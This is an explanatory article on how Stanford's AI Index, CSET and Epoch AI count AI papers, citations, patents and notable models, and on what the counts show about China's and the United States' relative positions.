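# China's lead in AI papers and patents and the US lead in notable AI models

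## What do the Stanford and CSET figures say, and how are they counted?

Comparisons of China and the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) usually use four counts: scientific papers, citations to them, patents, and AI models that specialists regard as important. China leads in the first three and the United States in the fourth. The usual source is the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

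The newest figures are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, which put the US behind Europe and slightly behind India. Chinese papers received 20.6% of all citations to AI papers, and American papers received 12.6%. China accounted for 74.2% of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%. The United States led in notable models, producing 50 in 2025 to China's 30.

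The common claim that the United States produces "the most-cited papers" concerns only the 100 most-cited papers of each year. Of the top 100 for 2024, 46 had an author at a US institution and 41 had an author at a Chinese one. Citation share counts citations to every paper, so China can lead on that measure while the United States leads in the top 100. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's summary of the report, credits the United States with more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, and China with more papers, citations and patents.

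### The organisations behind the numbers

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes the AI Index as an independent initiative within HAI that grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a separate long-running project. The Index has tracked the field since 2017 under a steering committee of academics and people from industry. Its staff compile much of it from other groups' data, which they put into a common format and write commentary on, so a "Stanford figure" often comes from another group.

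Stanford's AI Index used to take its data on papers and patents from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's school of foreign service. CSET also publishes its own numbers through a data project called the Emerging Technology Observatory. The project's *Country Activity Tracker*, a public online dashboard for comparing countries on AI research, patents and private investment, went online in August 2022 and had its last major data update in October 2025. Because the underlying data change at least once a quarter, a Chinese share attributed to "CSET" may come from the dashboard on a particular day or from an old edition of the AI Index that used CSET's data, and the two may differ.

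The model counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies and forecasts AI development. Epoch AI keeps a database of models going back to the 1950s and manually marks some as notable, based on criteria such as record performance, heavy citation or historical importance. The AI Index counts the notable models in the database by country, as of one particular day.

### Four editions side by side

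Each figure in the table comes from the research chapter of the corresponding edition: Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 report. Each cell begins with the year the figure describes, which is always earlier than the year on the cover.

| Edition | Publication share | Citation share | Share of granted patents | Notable models |
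|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI 2023 | No overall figure. 2021, journals only: China 39.8%, US 10.0% | No overall figure. 2021, journals only: China 29.1%, US 15.1% | No figure by country | 2022: China 3, US 16 |
| Stanford HAI 2024 | No figure by country | No figure by country | 2022: China 61.1%, US 20.9% | 2023: China 15, US 61 |
| Stanford HAI 2025 | 2023: China 23.2%, US 9.2% | 2023: China 22.6%, US 13.0% | 2023: China 69.7%, US 14.2% | 2024: China 15, US 40 |
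| Stanford HAI 2026 | 2024: China 17.8%, US 7.3% | 2024: China 20.6%, US 12.6% | 2024: China 74.2%, US 12.1% | 2025: China 30, US 50 |

The first two rows have gaps because Stanford HAI's 2023 edition broke papers down by type and never printed a combined national share. China led in journal articles and also in conference papers, by 26.2% to 17.2%. The United States led in repository papers, which researchers post online before peer review, by 23.5% to 11.9%. It also led in citations to conference papers (23.9% to 22.0%) and to repository papers (29.2% to 21.0%). China's 39.8% share of journal articles and its later 23.2% share of all papers measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of a collapse.

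The 61% patent share still cited in articles and speeches is the 2024 edition's figure for 2022. Two later editions have replaced it.

### How a paper becomes a data point

An image recognition paper might have two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university. It has to go through three steps before it counts toward a country's share of AI papers.

The AI Index now takes its papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million research publications, and considers only English-language papers that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. This excludes papers in Chinese, as well as papers in fields such as sociology that rely heavily on machine learning, unless OpenAlex also classifies them as computer science. Stanford HAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that the restriction to computer science may lead to an undercount.

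Next, software called the CSO Classifier determines whether the paper is about AI by comparing its title and abstract with a catalogue of about 15,000 computer science topics. One part of the classifier finds direct mentions of a topic. Another finds papers that discuss a topic under another name, using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words have similar lists. A final part removes stray matches and adds broader topics. In the version used for the 2025 edition, 2,369 of the topics counted as AI. The classification is broad, with 40.9% of all the computer science publications in OpenAlex for 2024 counted as AI.

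The last step is to assign the paper to countries. OpenAlex lists the countries of each author's institutions, which it reads from the paper or, if it can't, infers from the author's most recent publications. Citizenship doesn't matter, so a Chinese national at Stanford adds to the American count. The AI Index then counts the paper in full for each country listed. Our image recognition paper therefore counts once for the United States and once for China, even though two of its three authors are at American institutions.

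The regional shares for 2024 in the 2026 edition, including papers with no known country, sum to 100% within rounding. If joint papers count twice, dividing by the number of papers would give a sum above 100%, so the denominator seems to be the larger total of country counts. Suppose the world produced only two papers, the joint one above and a purely Chinese one. China would have an author on both but hold two of the three counts, or 67%. "China produced 17.8% of AI papers" is fair shorthand, but the share of papers with at least one author in China must be somewhat higher.

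Each country credited with a paper also gets credit for the paper's citations, so if other researchers cite the joint paper 50 times, both countries get the credit. CSET's older method left out papers without citation data, and only a little over 70% of English-language AI papers had such data.

CSET assigned papers to countries in much the same way. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset behind the dashboard, also counts a paper once for each country where an author's institution is located. The counts differ in which papers they include and which of those the software classifies as AI. CSET trained its classifier on papers from arXiv, a large repository where authors and editors tag papers by subject.

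### How patents and models get a country

Both methods count patent families, which are sets of filings that protect the same invention. A company that patents one device in Beijing, Washington and Munich therefore adds one to the world total instead of three. Both methods identify AI inventions using keywords combined with the technical codes that patent offices assign.

CSET and Stanford HAI used different rules to assign patent families to countries. CSET assigned each family to the place where the inventor first filed. Since its 2025 edition, the AI Index has taken its patent data from PATSTAT, a worldwide database maintained by the European Patent Office, and in that edition Stanford HAI assigned each family to the office with the earliest recorded grant. If a firm files in China in January and in the United States in March, but the American office grants the patent first, the invention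 counts as Chinese under CSET's rule and American under Stanford HAI's.

Neither rule is based on where the inventor lives. The Emerging Technology Observatory states in its documentation that its data can show how many patents people filed at the US office but not how many belong to Americans, and that about half of the applications at the US office come from abroad. The documentation for the dashboard describes the place of first filing as a good proxy for the inventor's country. These statements are compatible, since a foreign firm that files at home before it files in America counts for its home country. But the proxy is imperfect, and the 2024 edition of the AI Index went further than CSET's own wording when it described a family first filed in the US as a patent "with U.S. inventors".

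A model counts toward a country's total if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution there, so a joint US–Chinese model counts toward both countries' totals.

### Why the editions do not form one series

It is tempting to read down the columns of the table as if they were a graph. The sources changed too much for that.

The 2023 edition of the AI Index took its papers from CSET's merged collection, which combined six sources. One was the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a very large Chinese database, and CSET used Chinese keywords to identify AI papers written in Chinese. For the 2024 edition, CSET dropped that database and a commercial one called Dimensions, added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar, and replaced its classifier. The 2024 chapter describes a count of English- and Chinese-language papers, but its appendix describes an English-language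 subset. The appendix is more detailed and probably more reliable. In the 2025 edition, the AI Index stopped using CSET's data for papers and patents and produced its own counts with OpenAlex, the CSO Classifier and PATSTAT. The 2026 edition used the same three.

Stanford HAI said in both 2024 and 2025 that its new numbers "differ slightly" from the old ones, but the count for 2021 fell by more than half between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The 2023 edition gives 496,000 AI papers for 2021. The 2024 edition gives 242,000 for 2022, up 1.1% from the year before, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. Both figures are for the same year, so the difference comes from how the papers were counted.

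The world totals in the 2024 and 2025 editions can't be compared to measure growth, because the two editions give different figures for 2022. The 2024 edition reports 242,000 papers for 2022. The 2025 edition reports 243,000 for 2023 and growth of 19.7% from the year before, which implies a 2022 total of around 203,000.

The patent count moved in the other direction. CSET's data gave 62,000 granted AI patents for 2022, while growth rates in the 2025 edition imply a higher count of about 95,000 for the same year. The US share also differs between editions. It was 54.1% of granted AI patents in 2010 according to the 2024 edition, but the 2025 edition has it peaking at 42.8% in 2015, so the two figures can't come from the same series. China's rise from 61.1% to 69.7% therefore combines real growth with changes in the database and counting rule, and these effects can't be separated using the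 published figures.

The rise in China's patent share from 69.7% to 74.2% is more reliable, because both figures come from PATSTAT. Even so, counts for past years change slightly between editions, and the world total for 2010 went from 3,833 patents in one edition to 3,866 in the next. For papers, the 2025 and 2026 editions use the same database and classifier, but the fall in China's share from 23.2% to 17.8% is not reliable evidence of a fall in output, because the proportion of papers with no known country nearly doubled between the two editions, to 39.3%.

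The model counts for past years change after publication because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The 2023 edition uses a snapshot from 14 November 2022, so its count of 16 American and 3 Chinese systems "in 2022" omits more than six weeks of the year. That edition also called them "significant machine learning systems"; the report began using "notable" in 2024.

### How the figures get mixed

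The 2026 edition came out in mid-April, and some coverage mixed its figures with those from the previous edition. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) credited China with 23.2% of AI publications, 20.6% of citations and 69.7% of patents, and attributed all three figures to the new report. Only the citation figure is in the new research chapter. The other two are from the 2025 edition and describe 2023. The article also called the patents "filings", but the figure counts granted patents.

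Comparing China's shares of AI papers and citations from different years can reverse the conclusion. Its 23.2% of papers and 20.6% of citations, measured a year apart, would suggest that Chinese papers attract fewer citations than their number would predict. In 2024, China had 17.8% of papers and 20.6% of citations, which suggests the opposite, though the papers without a known country make either inference shaky.

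The same article reported that China's notable models doubled from 15 to 30 in a year while America's grew more modestly. That again compares figures from two different editions. Within the 2026 edition, which uses a single snapshot, Stanford HAI found fewer new notable models in 2025 than in 2024 in every major region, including China and the United States.

Other reporters gave the correct figures in the same month. Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Fortune, 2026) dates the citation shares of 20.6% and 12.6% to 2024 and gives the model counts as 50 and 30. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* correctly gives 17.8% of papers and 74.2% of patents. The quickest way to tell which edition a report used is to check the patent share, which is 61.1% in the 2024 edition, 69.7% in the 2025 edition and 74.2% in the 2026 edition.

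## What does China's lead in papers, citations and patents show?

The apparent fall in China's share of AI papers, from 23.2% in 2023 to 17.8% in 2024, disappears when papers with no known country are excluded.

Such papers made up 39.25% of the 2024 total in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. That leaves 60.75%, of which China has 17.76 points and the United States 7.29. Among papers with a known country, the shares are therefore:

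- China: 17.76 / 60.75 = 29.2%
- United States: 7.29 / 60.75 = 12.0%

The 2025 edition had far fewer unassigned papers (20.65%). In its figures for 2023, dividing China's 23.20% by the 79.35% of papers that were assigned again gives 29.2%. The same calculation gives the United States 11.6%. So China's share did not fall by this measure. Stanford HAI attributes the jump in unassigned papers to changes in metadata coverage.

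The calculation assumes that the unassigned papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which is doubtful because they aren't a random sample. In 2023 they made up a fifth of all papers but received only 7.5% of citations, about a third as many per paper as the others. The mix of assigned papers also changed between the two editions. Universities' share of papers with a known affiliation fell from 84.9% to 68.1%, which is too fast for a real shift in who does AI research. So the exact match at 29.2% may be partly luck.

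China's first place is much more certain than its percentage. The United States would have produced more papers in 2024 only if its share of the unassigned papers were about 27 percentage points higher than China's. Among the assigned papers, China's share is 17 points higher than that of the United States.

Other counts also put China first. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes an analysis by the research technology company Digital Science of papers from 2000 to 2024 in its Dimensions database. The company also found that China is the strongest collaborator of AI researchers in the US, the UK and the EU, so many "Chinese" papers are also American or European. Poleg's online chart, *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, uses OpenAlex but counts only articles whose main topic is AI. It shows that China had roughly twice the American share in 2025.

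Paper counts for later years will be harder to interpret because researchers now use AI to help write many papers. A country's count may soon depend on how freely its researchers use AI to write and on how repositories respond.

### Where China leads and where it doesn't

National totals hide large differences between fields. The Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac, a dashboard of English-language research from 2019 to 2024, gives figures by field. The table shows each country's share of all papers and of the most-cited tenth. The fourth column, calculated from the Almanac's paper counts, shows the proportion of each country's own papers in that tenth.

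| Field | Share of papers | Share of most-cited tenth | Own papers in most-cited tenth | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | China 25%, US 14% | China 33%, US 24% | China 13%, US 16% | China 22.3, US 33.9 |
| Computer vision | China 35%, US 11% | China 44%, US 20% | China 13%, US 18% | China 25.2, US 45.6 |
| Large language models | China 29%, US 15% | China 24%, US 22% | China 8%, US 14% | China 37.3, US 80.3 |
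| Natural language processing | China 18%, US 15% | China 20%, US 26% | China 11%, US 17% | China 23.4, US 42.7 |
| AI safety | China 12%, US 21% | China 16%, US 30% | China 14%, US 14% | China 35.5, US 48.1 |

China's biggest lead is in computer vision, the analysis of images and video, where the Emerging Technology Observatory counted more than three Chinese papers for every American one. The Observatory also found that China has almost twice as many papers as the United States on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only a narrow lead in the most-cited tenth. The United States leads the most-cited tenth in the Observatory's figures for natural language processing, the wider field of getting computers to handle human language. It also leads in AI safety, though the Observatory found that Chinese output there grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

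The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* shows China and the United States nearly level in autonomy, which includes self-driving technology (China 19%, US 18%), and the United States ahead in medical uses of AI (US 21%, China 15%). The Observatory's older figures, for 2017 to 2022, show China ahead in robotics (China 26%, US 17%).

Chinese AI papers are more likely than average to be highly cited. The fourth column shows that 13% of them are in the most-cited tenth, compared with the roughly 10% expected if citations had nothing to do with country. That is hard to reconcile with the common claim that China's lead consists of large numbers of papers that nobody reads. The American share is higher still, and China falls below 10% only in large language models.

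China's first place in the most-cited tenth of papers is new in CSET's data. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, had the United States ahead by 36% to 31%. In the newer figures, the American share is a third lower, at 24%, even though the two periods share four of their six years. CSET improved its records of authors' affiliations in between, so some of the reversal probably comes from better data.

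China's lead also depends on how a field is defined. CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024) summarised an Axios article that used CSET data to report that China led in more than half of AI's prominent fields. *How Innovative Is China in AI*, a 2024 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, found the two countries almost level in generative AI, with about 12,450 Chinese and 12,030 American publications. Five of the ten institutions with the most-cited generative AI research were American and one was Chinese.

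### Citation share and home bias

AI papers from East Asia and the Pacific received about as many citations as those from North America in 2017. By 2023, East Asia and the Pacific received 37.1% of citations and North America 15.6%. According to Stanford HAI, China passed both Europe and the United States in the late 2010s. China's share fell from 22.6% in 2023 to 20.6% in 2024, close to Europe's 19.5%, while the American share barely changed. Citations to papers that lost their country label may explain some of China's decline.

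These shares also allow a comparison of citations per paper. Dividing a country's share of citations by its share of publications gives a rough average, and unassigned papers don't affect the ratio between two countries' averages if missing labels affect both equally. American papers averaged about 1.45 times as many citations as Chinese papers in 2023 and 1.49 times as many in 2024. CSET's averages of 33.9 for American papers and 22.3 for Chinese papers give a ratio of 1.52. By all three estimates, which come from two databases, the average American AI paper gets about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one. Part of CSET's gap is due to age, because Chinese output more than doubled between 2019 and 2024 and newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

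Another problem with citation counts is home bias, the tendency to cite work from one's own country. The most careful study of it for China is *Paper tiger* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025). It covers 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals across 20 scientific fields, and traces about 202 million citations to them from any journal in Web of Science, a large research database. If an article lists addresses in several countries, the study credits each country with a fraction of it.

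They found that 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles came from China, and 37.1% of the citations to American articles came from the United States. An obvious reply is that a large research community will naturally cite itself a great deal, since so many of the people who could cite a Chinese paper are in China. Qiu and colleagues built this into their measure:

home bias = home share of citations − share of the world's papers

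If researchers ignored nationality when citing, a country with 15% of the world's papers would supply about 15% of the citations to any country's work, including its own. China produced about 14.9% of papers but supplied 57.2% of the citations to Chinese work, a home bias of 42.3 points. India and Iran had the next highest bias, at 23.2 points each, and the US had 15.9. China's bias has risen from 28.5 points in 2000, and it remained after adjusting for distance and language.

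To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the number expected from its size, which in practice cuts the country's total by its home bias. China's 16.9 million citations fall by about 42%, to roughly 9.8 million, and China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

The study includes computer science but does not separate out AI, and it leaves out articles in conference proceedings and repositories, where much AI research appears. China's home bias was the largest of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. The fourth place doesn't carry over to AI, because it rests on citations accumulated since 2000, when China produced 1.1% of the articles in these journals. By 2021 it produced 25.8% of all the articles and 42.5% of those in computer science.

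As a rough test, applying the study's two corrections to the 2024 AI citation shares lowers China's share from 20.6% to 11.9% and the US share from 12.6% to 10.6%. China still leads, but by about one point instead of eight. Home bias in AI could be larger or smaller than in science as a whole.

The correction may also be too harsh, because it uses broad fields and Chinese researchers are concentrated in some parts of AI. A computer vision researcher in Beijing will mostly cite other computer vision papers, over a third of which have Chinese authors. In data on computer science as a whole, that would look like home bias. Qiu and colleagues do have some evidence against this explanation. In countries with a strong home bias, they found that home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They did not establish why, but suggest that Chinese researchers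 may cite colleagues who have influence over funding and promotion.

Another possibility is that foreigners cite Chinese work too little. Qiu and colleagues also studied chemistry in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants* (2022). They found that Chinese articles got half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries did, and 28% fewer after controlling for quality. Suppose a set of Chinese papers deserves 50 citations from home and 50 from abroad, but gets only 36 from abroad. Its home share rises from 50% to 58%, even though Chinese researchers haven't cited it too much. Discounting the home citations would then penalise these papers a second time.

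### What the patent share measures

China's lead is largest in patents. In 2024 it received about 98,000 AI patents (74.2% of the world total), while the United States received about 16,000 (12.1%). China's share was still rising, as its grants grew by more than the world total did between 2023 and 2024 and grants to the rest of the world fell. China also received more AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants than the United States (7.0 compared with 4.7), so its larger population doesn't explain the whole gap.

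China leads in AI patents, but American ones receive more citations. Stanford HAI reports that 51.9% of later patents' citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024 went to American patents and 29.8% to Chinese ones. It also followed patents for up to ten years after publication and estimated that 19% of American patents remain uncited, against 44% of Chinese ones.

Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of patents doesn't show what its patents are worth, because the two shares cover different periods. The patent shares, 12.1% for the United States and 74.2% for China, describe a single year, while the citation shares, 51.9% and 29.8%, cover fifteen years of patents. Dividing them would make an American patent appear to be worth more than ten Chinese ones. But the United States had 42.8% of grants in 2015, and those patents have had a decade to collect citations,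 while most of China's patents are recent.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose all patents are equally good and each receives exactly one citation a year. In 2015 the world grants 100 patents, of which America gets 40 and China 20. In 2024 it grants 1,000, of which America gets 120 and China 740. By the end of 2025 the American patents have 400 + 120 = 520 citations and the Chinese ones 200 + 740 = 940. Dividing these totals by each country's share of 2024 patents would make the American patents look 3.4 times as good as the Chinese ones.

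The share of patents that remain uncited is a better comparison because it covers patents of the same age, and China does worse on that measure too. But China's 44% is close to South Korea's 42%, and few people conclude that South Korean patents are worthless. The United States may be the unusual case, because inventors everywhere favour patents from their own country and American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, which tends to lengthen their reference lists. Stanford HAI also notes that researchers have questioned whether forward citations measure technological impact.

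Citations between the two countries are a reason not to dismiss Chinese patents. Stanford HAI found that American filings cite Chinese patents frequently, and far more than Chinese filings cite American ones. Some of this difference must come from the number of Chinese patents and from the longer reference lists in American filings. But a patent usually cites an earlier document because that document bears on whether the invention is new, and American applicants and examiners repeatedly find Chinese patents that do.

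### Why people file patents

People apply for patents for different reasons in different countries. Patent offices also apply different standards, so 1,000 grants from one office are not equivalent to 1,000 from another.

From 1999, local governments in China reimbursed patent application fees and sometimes added a bonus, so an applicant could profit from a patent on a useless invention. National five-year plans later set targets for patents per head. In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by that June and all patent subsidies by 2025. The plan for 2021–25 also switched to a target for "high-value" patents, a category that includes those with foreign counterparts. China's share of grants kept rising, so application subsidies are unlikely to be the main cause of the recent growth. They may still account for some of the patents granted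 in 2024, since some of those applications were filed before the subsidies ended. Other rewards also remained, such as lower taxes for high-tech firms that own intellectual property.

Foreign filing is a more demanding test, since applying in several countries is expensive and suggests that the owner expects to make money from the invention. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI*, a July 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and other intellectual property, provides the best recent evidence. It counts generative AI patent families by where the inventors are based. Inventors in China accounted for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025, or about three-quarters, so foreign companies filing in China don't explain its lead. These are published applications, though, and patent offices will reject some of them.

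Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 were international (published in two or more jurisdictions). WIPO attributes the low figure partly to China's weight in the total, because Chinese applicants mostly file at home. The 9% covers all countries, so it does not show how many Chinese families are international. The share may also rise, because applicants often file at home first and abroad later, and WIPO cautions that many of these patents are too young to judge. A purely domestic patent is not necessarily a bad one, since a company that sells only in China has little reason to pay for protection in Germany.

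A single company can greatly change a country's total. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank had 2,985 generative AI patent families by the end of 2025, almost all published that year, which made it the world's largest owner. Japan's annual count rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and Japan overtook South Korea. Without SoftBank, the 2025 figure would have been about 850.

Other companies hardly patent. As of late 2025 OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide, while the Chinese insurer Ping An had 2,240 generative AI families and State Grid, China's electricity network operator, had 1,144. WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. The Chinese model developer DeepSeek isn't among the 25 largest owners either. OpenAI still released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation, so a country could lead in the most capable models and barely appear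 in the patent count.

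## Does the United States still lead in notable models and the most-cited papers?

The United States leads in both. It has a clear lead in the number of notable models, and its best models are several months ahead of China's best. Its lead in the 100 most-cited papers shrank from 31 papers for 2021 to five for 2024.

### Which models count as notable

According to Epoch AI's documentation, a model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

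- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- It cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has more than one million monthly users.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually because it set a record on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).
- It is historically significant.
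- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be at least as notable as models that pass the other tests.

Epoch AI's page for the database gives a citation threshold of 1,000 instead of 5,000. The difference probably matters little for recent models, since few collect even 1,000 citations in their first months, but it could change the counts for older years.

Some of these tests make it easier for American models to qualify. The cost test favours them most directly, because American companies spend far more on computing power. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost at least $5 million, and a Chinese company that trained a good model for less would have to qualify in another way. The citation test favours models with papers in English, which more researchers can read. The benchmark test may also favour them, since many of the best-known benchmarks are in English.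 The user test is easier for Chinese models to pass, because an app can reach a million people in China alone.

Epoch AI can only apply the tests to models it knows about. In an analysis of data from January 2025, it said it had made a focused effort to find Chinese models, but that its coverage of them "may still be worse" because its staff have more trouble finding models through Chinese-language documents and websites. It thinks the problem is limited for frontier models. Most of the missing models are therefore probably in the middle ranks, and adding them would raise China's count without changing which country has the best model.

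### Did China's count double?

China's count of notable models appears to double from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025 because the two figures come from different editions of the AI Index, and Epoch AI added many 2024 models between editions. *Research and Development* (2026), the research chapter of Stanford HAI's newer edition, reports that counts fell in every major region in 2025. If China's count fell to 30 and the American count fell to 50, the revised 2024 counts must be at least 31 for China, up from 15, and at least 51 for the United States, up from 40.

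| Country | 2024, first published count | 2024, minimum implied by the 2026 edition | 2025, snapshot of 12 February 2026 | 2025, Stanford's web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 51 | 50 | 59 |
| China | 15 | 31 | 30 | 35 |

The revised counts for 2024 were probably close to these minimums, because the world total fell only from 98 to 95 between the two years.

The first count for 2024 therefore left out at least half of China's notable models and at least a fifth of America's. One likely reason is late discovery, since Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days but can take months to add less prominent ones. Another could be a change in the criteria for inclusion, since one short definition on Epoch AI's database page doesn't mention training cost. The American lead, first reported as 40 to 15, was closer to five to three.

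The 2025 counts have also grown, from 50 American and 30 Chinese models in the report to 59 and 35 on Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter. This time both counts rose by almost the same percentage, so the ratio is still about five to three. The counts provide no good evidence that China gained on the United States in number of models between 2024 and 2025.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

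A count gives every notable model the same weight. OpenAI and Google together released 31 in 2025, one more than all of China in the same snapshot, partly because they release many models. The world total fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, even though models became far more capable over that period.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's capability. By this measure, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

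The length of the gap in months depends on how it is measured, because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three ways to measure it. Suppose the best American model scores 140 from January and 150 from July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The Chinese model is three months behind if you count from the American model just above it, and nine months behind if you count from the one just below. A straight line through the American scores reaches 145 in April, which gives a gap of six months. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher than the Chinese one, which gives three months here. Its seven-month average may therefore be somewhat low.

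Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this lag is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

The average difference in score was 8 ECI points, about the same as in December 2025, when the best American model scored 154.0 and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The lag in months had shrunk since then, but the difference in ability apparently hadn't, partly because the frontier now moves faster. Epoch AI found that it has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Seven months of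 progress amounts to 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. The scores are uncertain, though, and the range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153.

Other measurements from 2026 vary widely:

- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla in September.
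- Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- The same firm's figure had fallen to about 3% by October, as the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimates a gap of two to three months.

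The percentages are hard to interpret because, on a benchmark with a maximum score, the gap tends to shrink as the leaders approach the maximum, even if the models still differ on harder problems. The estimates in months are easier to compare, and most fall between four and eight. Chinese models do lead some rankings. In June, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of one for agentic coding (writing software with little supervision).

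The gap could also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). This is a forecast and shouldn't be counted among the measurements.

### What does a 2.7% gap mean?

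Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, gives the best-known figure for the gap, 2.7%. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

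Arena's scores resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two scores predicts how often one side will win. On the standard Elo scale, and leaving ties aside:

chance that voters prefer Claude = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

The 2.7% gap means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time, but the gap would be 39 / 464, or 8.4%. The Next Web also mistakenly treated the 2.7% as percentage points and compared it with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points on benchmarks in 2023.

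Arena's earlier scores are a better comparison. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune. With a gap that size, voters would prefer GPT-4 at least 85% of the time, so China has caught up a great deal. But it did most of that before 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the top American model in February 2025, and the gap was wider a year later.

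The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap equals roughly five months of progress, which fits the estimates above. The conversion is rough because scores change as new models and votes arrive.

A five-month lag is hard to reconcile with the heading "The Lead Evaporates" in Lynch's summary. Stanford HAI also wrote that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. But State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the industry, found that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena by mid-2026. A brief tie in early 2025 may explain some of the stronger claims.

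Arena has other weaknesses. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that companies can try out several versions of a model before making one public, and that training on data like Arena's improves a model's ranking. Votes may also miss differences in ability, because many people ask questions that both models can answer well.

### The 100 most-cited papers

The American lead in top-cited papers has shrunk every year since 2021:

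| Year of papers | US papers in top 100 | Chinese papers in top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Until 2023 this was mostly an American decline, and other countries took some of the places. China's count barely changed until 2024, when it rose by seven.

The last row is the least certain because papers from 2024 have had little time to collect citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list can shift as citations accumulate. If three Chinese papers replaced three American ones, China would lead by 44 to 43.

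Joint papers complicate the comparison further because each country gets full credit for them. The ten countries and regions in Stanford HAI's chart have a total of 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024, up from 119 for 2023. Hong Kong is listed separately, with 15 papers. If six or more of those had no author in mainland China, including Hong Kong in China's total would put China ahead of the United States.

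The American advantage is greatest among the very top papers. China has overtaken the United States in the most-cited tenth of AI papers, according to CSET. But the United States still leads narrowly in the 100 most-cited papers, a group equal to about one in every 2,600 of the papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024.

Some of the American decline may come from companies publishing less. Industry's count of top 100 papers fell by 13, from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024, while the American count fell by 12. Yet industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as training data size for several of their largest models. Companies that keep those facts secret have good reason to keep their best research secret too.

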